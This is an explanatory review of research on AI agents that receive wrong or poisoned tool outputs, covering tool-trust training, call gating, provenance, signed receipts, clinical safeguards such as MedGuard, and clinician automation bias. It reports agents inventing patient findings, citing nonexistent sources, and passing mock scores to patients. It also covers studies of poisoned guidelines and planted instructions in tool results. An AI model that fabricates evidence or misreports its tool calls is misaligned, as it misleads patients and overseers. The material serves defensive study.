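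Even when steering works, rejecting a wrong number is easier than finding the right one. At a steering strength of 0.25, Qwen's adoption rate fell by 13 points, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points. The test may have made recovery unusually hard because it limited the models to 300 tokens per turn, which left little room to redo a calculation.

### Learning which tool to trust

Training looks more promising when an agent has two tools that make different mistakes. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that can read images, as an agent to answer multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Its tools were two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B.

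During training, the prompt told the agent to pick one of its two tools at random whenever they disagreed. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1. The agent also earned 0.1 for writing its tool calls in the right format and 0.1 for marking its final answer properly, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.2.

This is the same type of reinforcement learning that failed to help in the Seoul study, again with a reward for right answers. But here, when the tools disagree, some of the agent's attempts follow one tool and some follow the other. If one tool is right, those attempts get different rewards, and the agent can learn from the comparison. Each tool may also be better at certain kinds of question, which gives the agent a pattern to learn. In the Seoul training data, every question came with both correct and corrupted results, so the agent couldn't tell from the question which to expect.

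Huai and colleagues tested the agent on 618 questions. The last column covers conflicts in which one of the tools was right.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct tool chosen in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 52.4% | – |
| MedGemma-4B alone | 66.7% | – |
| Lingshu-7B alone | 70.2% | – |
| General model combining both tools, untrained | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Trained agent | 73.8% | 63.8% |

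The trained agent learned something about the tools, but not much. The reported percentages imply that there were 174 such conflicts and that Lingshu was right in about 98, so always trusting Lingshu would have been correct 56% of the time. The agent chose correctly in 111 cases, only 13 more. On the largest of the three question sets, where the tools were about equally accurate, it did little better than chance, choosing correctly 56.3% of the time.

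One of its successes shows why the training could still be useful. The untrained agent sided with Lingshu, probably because Lingshu gave a more detailed explanation, while the trained agent followed MedGemma's short, correct answer. An agent that has seen how often each tool is right has less need to rely on fluency, which is a poor guide to accuracy.

This kind of training doesn't directly protect the agent when both tools make the same mistake. What the agent learned could also become outdated as soon as a developer updates either tool. The experiments used only two tools because training time rises sharply with each one added, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for an agent with twenty.

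### Deciding before the call

A developer can also keep some outputs from reaching the agent. The code-confidence threshold described earlier acts after a program has run, whereas *ToolGate* acts before a tool is called. It works with agents that use tools such as text recognition and object detection to answer questions about images.

The reason for acting early is that many calls add nothing. The researchers asked a Qwen3-VL-30B agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.9%. The other 78.3% of calls didn't change whether the answer was right, though some of them may still have been useful, since a result can help several steps later.

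Wrong outputs caused some of the harm, but the rate given earlier, 43 correct beliefs overturned in 309 cases, is only a rough estimate. An image-reading model judged whether each output could be checked against the image and whether it was correct, and two rounds of judging disagreed on at least one of these points for 35% of the calls.

In a controlled test, researchers showed an agent an image of an object along with a false report that a detector had found no such object. The agent's average probability that the object was visible was 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the report was correct. Telling the agent to distrust reports that contradict the image raised the 0.14 to only 0.46. Keeping a misleading output out of the context may therefore work better than asking the agent to discount it.

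*ToolGate* does this in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A small classifier reads the question, the agent's reasoning so far, its earlier calls and their outputs, and the proposed call.
3. The classifier estimates the probability that the call is worth making.
4. If the probability is at least 0.5, the tool runs. Otherwise the agent receives a fixed message that the program skipped the call.

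The ideal quantity to estimate is the call's effect on the final answer:

value of the call = P(correct answer if the tool runs) − P(correct answer if it doesn't)

Nobody can observe both outcomes in a single run, so as a substitute the researchers counted a past call as worthwhile only if it changed the agent's immediate answer from wrong to right and the final answer was also right.

| Agent and classifier | Average accuracy | Tool calls per question | Token cost |
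|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, no classifier | 70.8% | 2.73 | 100% |
| 30B, trained on other kinds of question | 71.2% | 1.00 | 64% |
| 30B, trained on similar questions | 72.5% | 1.02 | 67% |
| 235B, no classifier | 75.2% | 1.34 | 100% |
| 235B, trained on other kinds of question | 75.3% | 0.20 | 69% |

The main benefit is fewer tool calls. When the 30B agent was asked to judge for itself whether each call was worthwhile, it made more calls (5.88 per question) and its accuracy fell to 60.0%. An outside classifier given only the agent's choice of tool reached 72.1%, nearly as good as the full version, so much of what the classifier learned was which tools this agent overuses.

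*ToolGate* evaluates a call without access to its output, so it can't distinguish a correct result from a wrong one. It may also skip a call that the agent needs. That is a reasonable risk when the agent can look at the image itself, but an agent asked for a patient's potassium level can't get it without the call.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

After an output reaches the agent, a separate program can still check how the agent uses it. This requires provenance, a record of where each value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a record as a graph. Its nodes are actions, such as a database query, and pieces of content, such as a result or a sentence in the answer. Its links show how the nodes are related. For example, one link shows that a query generated the result "4.1", and another shows that the agent derived the sentence "your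 potassium is normal" from that result.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between content that influenced an answer and content that supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and an agent can cite a page that it didn't use. The links also differ in how far an auditor can rely on them:

| How the link was made | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program recorded it | This query returned 4.1 | An auditor can check it in the log |
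| A person or model inferred it later | The result supports the sentence | Depends on the judge, or on rerunning the task with the result changed |
| The agent declared it | "According to the laboratory record" | Weakest, because the citation may be wrong |

More detailed logging therefore can't settle every question. If a developer wants to know whether a result changed the agent's decision, Wang and colleagues recommend spending money on the ability to replay runs rather than on logging every token. To find out whether a result supports a claim, someone has to compare the two using a consistent standard.

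Even a well-supported claim can be false. In the Seoul study, an agent that named Olaf Scholz as the current chancellor could have cited a search result containing the same error. A provenance graph would show a valid query, a result and an accurate quotation. The graph would help an engineer trace the mistake to the search tool, but only after someone had noticed that the answer was wrong.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim to an exact passage, the version of the source, and the steps that led to the claim. If a page later changes, an auditor can use the recorded version to tell whether the agent misread the page or the page had different content at the time.

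### Signed receipts for tool calls

An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it, since that person or program could edit it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of protection against this, although their selection was not exhaustive. Several recent designs address the problem with signed receipts. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the process works as follows:

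1. The model requests a tool call.
2. The program that runs the agent makes the call.
3. The program computes a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
4. It signs these hashes, the tool's name and the time with a secret key that the model can't access.
5. It stores the receipt, then gives the model the output and the receipt's number.

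The model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. If it writes "no interactions found" and cites a receipt that doesn't exist, a simple check detects the fabrication. The developer also needs a rule for claims that cite no receipt, or the model could avoid the check by leaving the receipt out.

A receipt can record a failure as well as a success. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) includes one field for whether the tool ran and another for whether the call succeeded, so a timed-out query can't pass for a completed one. The system provides no way to sign the model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool.

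What a receipt proves depends partly on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares designs that give the signing key to the agent's platform, the agent itself or the service that receives the request. A platform that signs its own receipts could sign a false one, so an outside auditor may prefer the service's signature.

The timing of the signature also matters. A signature from the code executor would have exposed the altered numbers in the Seoul study, because the researchers changed them after the code had run. If the agent's program had signed the output after that change, the wrong numbers would have come with a valid receipt.

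*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that only two of the four vendors it examined offer cryptographic signing related to tool calls. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so its API can confirm that Claude wrote them. OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls and AWS Bedrock logs activity, but neither signs individual calls. A signature on the model's reasoning or request doesn't cover the tool's output.

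Another check can compare the answer with the receipts. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the agent can't finish until a separate program approves its answer. The task's requirements list the values needed, whom or what they must describe, the period they must cover and the calculations allowed. For each value, the agent submits the receipts and names the calculation it used. A potassium level from another patient's record would fail this check, as long as the record identifies the patient correctly. The check is more precise than the abstention monitor that searched answers for unsupported numbers, because it doesn't treat the numbers in a numbered list as data.

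Suppose an agent tells a patient that their potassium is 4.1. Each kind of evidence supports a different conclusion:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | The log contains a query that returned 4.1 | Someone may have edited the log |
| Signed receipt | The key holder recorded this query and this result, and nobody has altered the receipt since | The laboratory may have mixed up two samples |
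| Link to a passage and version | That version of the record contains 4.1 | The record may be out of date |
| Approval before finishing | The value meets the listed requirements and matches the recorded result | The record or the requirements may be wrong |

A receipt shows that a tool ran but doesn't show that the output was correct, so developers should be careful how they label such outputs for users and other agents. *Epistemic Guard* has a category called "TOOL_VERIFIED", which a reader could easily take to mean that somebody has checked the value. A label such as "Returned by the laboratory system at 09:15" would be less likely to mislead.

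## Wrong tool outputs in clinical agents

A signed receipt can prove that a record query returned a potassium of 4.1, but a doctor can use the number only if it is a current, confirmed result from the right test on the right patient. Agents that work with patient data often don't check these conditions. In one recent experiment, a program placed between the agent and its tools prevented many of the resulting failures but caused some new ones.

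### What makes a result valid for a patient

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write database queries to find patients with certain diagnoses and laboratory values, and agents that run image classifiers on chest X-rays, like the X-ray agent with two medical models described earlier. Other agents use medical calculators or search PubMed, a database of medical papers. A calculator can give a wrong result if the agent enters the wrong weight or age. A classifier makes some errors even on clear images, and a literature search may return a study of the wrong kind of patient.

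The result of a record query must meet four conditions, each of which a program can check using a field in the record.

| Condition | How a potassium of 4.1 could fail it | Field to check |
|---|---|---|
| Right person | It belongs to another patient with the same name | Patient identifier |
| Right test | It comes from urine, and the agent needs a blood level | Test code |
| Final status | It is a preliminary value that the laboratory may still change | Status |
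| Right time | The patient has since started a drug that affects potassium | Time of the sample |

In FHIR, HL7's widely used standard for exchanging health records, a result's status is preliminary until steps such as signing and release are complete, and then final. A laboratory can later mark a final result as amended, or as corrected if the original value was wrong. It can also withdraw a result as "entered in error". An agent that reads only the number could give a withdrawn result the same weight as a final one.

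Agents often fail to detect when a record belongs to the wrong person. In *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, six models copied diagnosis codes from emergency visits into patient records, ten visits at a time, and could write "UNKNOWN" if unsure. When the researchers replaced one visit's header with another patient's, GPT-4.1 wrote "UNKNOWN" in only 17.4% of runs. When they changed the patient's age or one digit of the record number, it never did. A wrong digit could be a typing error in the right patient's chart, so copying the code isn't always a mistake. But the agent can't determine whether the digit is a typing error, and an ordinary program can compare two identifiers exactly with very little computation.

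A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent used valid evidence. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agentic systems on 750 real patient cases. All of them gave definite answers more often than their evidence justified, and up to a fifth of the correct verdicts relied on a line of inquiry that the case writers had ruled out.

### Six faults in a test record system

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, measured how clinical agents cope with faulty tools. Their test, MedToolFault, has 255 tasks in a virtual hospital record system and uses six classes of fault. Sixty of the tasks require the agent to write to the record, such as by entering an order. MedGuard is a program that tries to protect agents from the faults.

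| Fault | What happens | Faulted runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The server rejects the search term "patient" because the field is now called "subject" | 152 |
| Temporary failure | The server returns an error | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | The agent receives an old result | 71 |
| Patient mismatch | The agent receives another patient's results | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A cache returns a preliminary value that conflicts with the main record | 104 |
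| Ambiguous write | The request times out, and the server has saved the order in half the runs | 120 |

A run counts as a safe success if it meets three requirements:

safe success = correct answer **and** all required changes made **and** no forbidden change made

An unsafe state is any forbidden change to the record, such as an order for the wrong patient, a duplicate order or an unnecessary one. An agent that leaves out a required order fails the task but doesn't create an unsafe state, so the number of unsafe states can fall simply because an agent does less. The number also doesn't measure harm to patients, since some forbidden changes would matter much more than others.

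Zhan and colleagues tested nine configurations of eight small models, running one model both with and without its reasoning mode. On tasks that a configuration solved when there were no faults, the unprotected agent failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults.

Like the override rate, this figure leaves out tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway. But it doesn't measure overreliance, because about half of the faults (407 of 806) were explicit errors, which can stop an agent without misleading it. Only 279 gave the agent wrong, outdated or unconfirmed data.

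### How MedGuard checks a read

MedGuard intercepts the agent's tool calls and makes its checks through functions that the agent could also use. When an agent requests a patient's potassium results, MedGuard works roughly as follows:

1. It sends the query. If the server rejects a search term, MedGuard looks up the current term in the server's public description of its interface. If the server fails temporarily, MedGuard retries a limited number of times.
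2. It reads the results from the main record, not from a cached copy, and fetches any further pages.
3. It checks that each result has the right patient identifier and test code.
4. It keeps only results marked final, amended or corrected.
5. It gives the agent the valid results in the order and number requested. If it can't complete the checks, it returns a general verification error.

This covers the first three conditions well, but timing still depends on the agent. If the agent needs a value from the last 24 hours but asks only for the latest one, MedGuard may return a result from last month because the request included no time limit.

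### How MedGuard handles a write that times out

Suppose an agent orders a potassium supplement and the request times out. The agent gets the same message whether or not the server saved the order, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help the agent decide whether to resend it. The patient may get two doses if the agent resends an order that the server saved, or none if it doesn't resend one that the server lost.

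MedGuard looks for the answer in the record:

1. Before sending the order, it lists the patient's existing equivalent orders.
2. It sends the order.
3. If the outcome is unclear, it lists the equivalent orders again and compares the two lists.
4. If there is exactly one new order, it treats the write as complete. If there is none, it sends the order once more. If there are several, or the comparison fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

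This worked well in the basic test. In the 60 runs where the server had saved the order before timing out, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode created 5 duplicate orders without protection and 51 with a simple retry rule. With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations created any, though Llama and Phi had created none without it either.

### The gains and what produced them

The first three columns show the share of safe successes. The last column shows MedGuard's gain in faulted runs, counting only tasks that the unprotected agent solved without faults, so it doesn't equal the difference between the two columns before it.

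| Configuration | No faults, unprotected | Faults, unprotected | Faults, with MedGuard | Gain in points on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 |
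| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 |

All nine gains are too large to be due to chance, although Qwen2.5-14B's gain over the full set of tasks could be. Five configurations did slightly better with both faults and MedGuard than with neither, so MedGuard probably also prevents some ordinary mistakes, such as missing a second page of results.

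A follow-up experiment compared MedGuard with two simpler kinds of help. One was a checklist in the prompt for verifying identity, evidence and the outcome of writes. The other gave the agent the evidence MedGuard uses, such as results from the main record, but let the agent decide what to do with it. The table shows safe successes in faulted runs.

| Model | Unprotected | Checklist | Evidence attached | MedGuard |
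|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

Valid evidence in the context helped these agents surprisingly little. Most of the benefit came from a program that filtered the results and decided whether to repeat a write. The same three models still gained 14 to 21 points over unprotected agents when every agent was limited to 12 tool calls, so extra calls don't explain the benefit. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no statistically significant improvement with MedGuard over the checklist.

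MedGuard's advantage over the checklist was much less certain on a separate set of 100 questions that required no writes and covered 45 patients. In 500 faulted runs, GPT-OSS-20B gave 133 correct answers without help, 175 with the checklist and 187 with MedGuard. For all four models tested, the difference between MedGuard and the checklist could have been due to chance.

### Where MedGuard fails

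MedGuard reduced unsafe states for some models and increased them for others. The table covers the 202 faulted runs per configuration on tasks that required a write.

| Model | Unsafe states, unprotected | Unsafe states, with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 22 | 71 |

With MedGuard, Phi completed about twice as many faulted tasks but created more than three times as many unsafe states. One likely reason is that a weak agent that used to get stuck while reading can now reach the writing step and make a different mistake there. Better access to records could make such an agent more dangerous.

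With Qwen3.5-9B, MedGuard had the opposite problem on tasks based on outside patient data. Unsafe states fell from 12 to 0 in 435 runs, but safe successes fell from 481 to 297 in 732 runs. MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general verification failure, so the agent kept repeating invalid requests and never made the required change. The same thing happened in runs without faults, where successes fell from 125 to 69 of 138. Passing on the original error message might solve this, but Zhan and colleagues haven't tested that version.

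The check on writes also works only if a new order is visible immediately. When the researchers temporarily hid an order that the server had saved, each of the four models tested failed all 60 of its runs. MedGuard sends another order when it finds no new one, so the safeguard itself can create a duplicate. It can also fail when someone else writes to the record at the same time. In that test, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 3 to 60 successes in 120 runs, but still failed half the time. This is a serious limitation because several people and programs often write to the same hospital record. Giving each order a unique number would be safer, provided the server rejected any number it had already received.

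The results come from small models, with at most 14 billion parameters in the main comparison, and from a test environment with ten task templates. Agents there always had access to a main record that counted as correct, which a real hospital may not be able to offer. Stronger models may need less help with reading, but they would still need some way to check an ambiguous write, because a timeout message doesn't show whether the write succeeded.

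### False advice in a discharge note

Even a note that meets all four conditions can contain bad advice. In a February 2026 study for *The Lancet Digital Health*, Eyal Klang, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested how models respond to such advice. They took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios written by doctors. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, they presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning.

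The 20 models accepted the false claims in about 32% of cases overall, according to the Reuters article *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* in The Straits Times. The rate was almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while other models accepted up to 63.6% of the claims.

The gap between 47% and 9% probably overstates the effect of the source, because the false claims also differed. Common health myths have often been debunked in public, so a model may have learned that they are false, but it can't have seen a rebuttal of a recommendation that researchers invented for one patient's note. In the Seoul study, naming Reuters or Reddit as the source of a wrong search result made almost no difference to how often agents adopted it. A fairer medical test would put the same false claim in both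 a note and a post.

The Mount Sinai models got the text from their prompts, not from a tool. But a record query would return the same note in the same words, and the Seoul agents adopted search errors about as often from a user's message as from a tool. A clinical agent would therefore probably accept a retrieved note about as readily as one in its prompt, unless it looked for other evidence. It has good reason to accept what the note records about the patient's stay, such as which drug the doctor prescribed. The note is weaker evidence that the dose is safe, so the agent should check the dose elsewhere before repeating it as advice.

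That check works only if the agent can recognise a sound source. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues gave 21 models 500 invented patient cases. Each case came with two guidelines labelled as tool results, one authentic and one altered, and the model had to choose the more trustworthy one. The models chose correctly in 59.4% of 10,500 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

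| Change to the guideline | Authentic guideline chosen |
|---|---|
| Marked as archived, with an old date | 93% |
| Fake citation added | 66% |
| Planted instruction added | 62% |
| Dose changed | 52% |
| Safety warning removed | 42% |

The models were much better at detecting an old version than a wrong dose. This somewhat supports showing the date and status of each result, although the prompt included an explicit instruction to judge trustworthiness, which most agents' prompts lack.

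The 42% may reflect the order of the guidelines rather than a preference for those without warnings. Eleven of the 21 models scored exactly 40% on these cases, which suggests that they didn't distinguish between the two guidelines and usually chose the first. GPT-4o mini, one of the eleven, chose the first guideline in 96% of all its trials.

### Adding tools to breast-cancer agents

Working tools don't always improve clinical advice either. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend treatment for 72 real patients of a private clinic in Brazil. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,147 scoring criteria based on the doctors' decisions, and a judge model added points for good recommendations and deducted them for bad ones. An agent that earned every available point and lost none would score 1.

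These totals are the sums of the reported scores for drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests. For the last column, the model created its own sub-agents, all with search tools, and a fact checker revised the result.

| Model | No tools | PubMed search | Web search | Sub-agents and fact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.362 | 0.393 | 0.431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.492 | 0.501 | 0.495 | 0.513 |
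| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.527 | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.577 |

PubMed search seems to have hurt the oldest model and helped the newest ones. Many of the differences could be due to chance, since the study's best score, 0.594 for Claude Opus 4.8 with sub-agents, had a standard deviation of 0.025. The scoring may also favour search, because Gemini 3.5 Flash used web and PubMed searches to write the criteria. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* likewise reports only modest accuracy gains from two agent systems with web browsing and code execution.

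The fact checker's effect also depended on the model. In a version with four fixed sub-agents, adding the checker raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's total from 0.519 to 0.584 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.469 to 0.405. The checker could run its own searches but couldn't see the results of earlier ones, so it had no direct way to compare a claim with the passage it came from.

An oncologist reviewed ten recommendations that Gemini 3.5 Flash had produced with sub-agents and a fact checker, and found 75 errors. The most common error, with 17 cases, was a correct recommendation with an incorrect justification. Another 15 errors were wrong or imprecise recommendations, and 12 were missing recommendations that were important. The agent also made incorrect claims about real sources in 12 citations, and cited sources that didn't exist in two more.

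Almeida and colleagues didn't plant any wrong search results, so these errors don't measure overreliance. Many of them probably arose after the search, when the agent misread a genuine source or applied it to the wrong situation. Linking each claim to an exact passage would help a reviewer find such errors, but someone would still have to read the passage. The oncologist took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes to check each recommendation, which is more time than most clinicians could spare for every patient.

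## From tool output to patient-facing text without clinician review

The oncologist who checked the breast-cancer recommendations spent about an hour and a half on each one. A health app can answer a patient in seconds without clinician review, meaning that no licensed professional reads and approves the text before the patient receives it. Only the patient is then left to catch a wrong tool output, and the patient sees only the finished text.

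### How a test value becomes a high risk

Suppose an app's developers are still building a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease. Until it works, it returns the same placeholder for everyone:

```
risk_score:   0.82
status:       mock
uncertainty:  not estimated
source:       risk tool, test version
```

The developers forget to disconnect it before launch. A patient asks about their risk of heart disease, and the agent calls the tool.

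| Stage | Text | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | The four fields above | Nothing |
| Agent's notes | "Risk tool: 0.82, no error range" | The status |
| First draft | "The risk tool gave you a score of 0.82, which is high." | The uncertainty |
| Reply to the patient | "Your results show that you have a high risk of heart disease." | The number and its source |

Each change looks like ordinary editing. The agent drops the status first, perhaps because it looks like a technical detail, although that field makes the score worthless. The agent also adds the word "high", though the tool gave no cut-off and its output doesn't show whether 0.82 is a probability, a percentile or a number of points. By the last stage, "your results" implies that somebody has tested this patient.

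The placeholder is no evidence about this patient, so the agent should have replied along these lines:

> I can't tell you your risk of heart disease, because the risk calculator in this app isn't working yet. Your doctor can estimate it from your age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing now, call the emergency services.

This reply leaves out the score because a patient might remember 0.82 and forget that it meant nothing. It also avoids the word "mock", which many patients wouldn't understand in this sense. The agent should separately report the fault to the developers.

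A safer design could have the app's program block every result marked "mock" in the live version and tell the agent that the tool is unavailable. The app then wouldn't depend on the agent noticing the status. Like MedGuard, this puts the rule in a program outside the model.

### Why prose hides weak evidence

The patient can't tell from the reply whether a finished tool calculated 0.82 from their own blood pressure and cholesterol, because the agent could have written the same sentence either way.

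Good writing doesn't show that a reply is accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison in which 49 health professionals rated 20 replies to patients, half written by doctors and half by GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but not for accuracy or relevance. Twenty replies are too few to rule out a modest difference in accuracy.

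Some of the loss is deliberate, since patients need plain language. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, give the hypothetical example of a consultant who has a model reword technical findings for a patient portal. The simpler version may lose precision or change the meaning. But plain language can still include the evidence. "Your potassium was normal in yesterday's blood test" is as easy to read as "your potassium is normal", and it also gives the source and age of the result.

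Agents seldom add such details when they matter most. In the Seoul study, only 4.2% of the search and code-executor answers that adopted an error warned the user about it.

Clinical agents also base conclusions on invented evidence. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* counted invented patient statements and measurements in simulated consultations.

| Agent system | Inventions | Blocked by a second model | Cases in which the rest affected the diagnosis |
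|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus, a general-purpose system | 728 | 532 | 69.6% |
| A medical version | 512 | 399 | 43.5% |
| A medical version with added tools | 461 | 367 | 36.0% |

The filter blocked about three quarters of the inventions in the first row, but the system produced an average of 3.4 per case, so most cases still had at least one left. A patient reading the diagnosis could not tell which findings were real.

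### What patients do with the answer

Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025 and found that 25% had used AI for health information or advice. It estimates that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a health provider after using AI. Only 4% of users strongly trusted the information's accuracy, so people evidently act on answers they don't fully trust.

People often ask AI about their own medical data. KFF, a US health policy organisation, polled adults in February and March 2026. Among those who used AI for health information, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 42% of adults who used AI for advice on physical health did not follow up with a clinician.

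These figures mean that many users would have no clinician to correct a false answer. They don't show how often the advice was wrong, and not following up isn't necessarily harmful, because many questions don't need a doctor.

A falsely low score is probably more dangerous than a falsely high one. A patient who reads that their risk is high may worry for nothing, but will probably see a doctor, who can correct the mistake. If the placeholder had been 0.05, the app would have told everyone that their risk was low, and someone with early symptoms might have stayed at home.

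Experiments suggest that readers are bad at spotting wrong advice. According to Digital Health Insights, researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed people answers to common medical questions without saying who had written them. Some answers came from doctors and the rest came from AI, some accurate and some with errors. The participants preferred the AI answers to the doctors', even when the AI answers were wrong.

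Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question. When they had access to AI advice, they almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Rewarding accuracy made participants rely on the AI less and override it more often.

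Those participants were answering questions, not making decisions about their own health. Patients have more reason to be careful, but they may also know less about the subject.

### How well doctors check AI drafts

Clinician review should help because a doctor knows more than the patient and can look at the record. The best figures in its favour come from notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

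*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians used relatively few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

But a clinician can edit a draft without questioning its medical judgement. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, studied this at a Boston hospital. They used GPT-4 to create 100 cancer scenarios with patient questions, which an oncologist then edited. They also used it to draft the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered questions themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

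The doctors judged that a draft carried a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was. The doctors assessed the drafts before editing, so these figures don't measure how much dangerous advice a patient would have received.

The edited replies were much closer to the drafts than to the replies doctors wrote themselves. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies but were less likely to include advice to come in for an examination, and the edited replies were similar to the drafts in content. Agreement between doctors on content, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.10 for their own replies and 0.52 for the edited ones. Chen and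 colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

Greater agreement among doctors could be an improvement if the draft is good, but if the draft is based on a mock score, several doctors would approve the same mistake.

Other studies planted errors, so they show more directly what reviewers miss. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

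| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the supposed AI suggestions, so the radiologists were in much the same position as an agent with a mock tool. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms shown with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, which is probably a higher error rate than a real product's, although rarer errors might be even harder to notice.

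Training in how to use AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that taught them, among other things, to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those physicians had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

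NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The no-feedback condition resolved the same ambiguity for agents.

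Less experienced clinicians may miss most errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none, and they were no better at detecting false statements when the clinical stakes were higher.

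The two most extreme results imply very different levels of protection. Suppose an app sends 1,000 messages a week and 20 contain a serious error. If review removes errors as well as it did in the speech-recognition notes, two or three will reach patients. If reviewers catch 15.8% of the errors, about 17 will.

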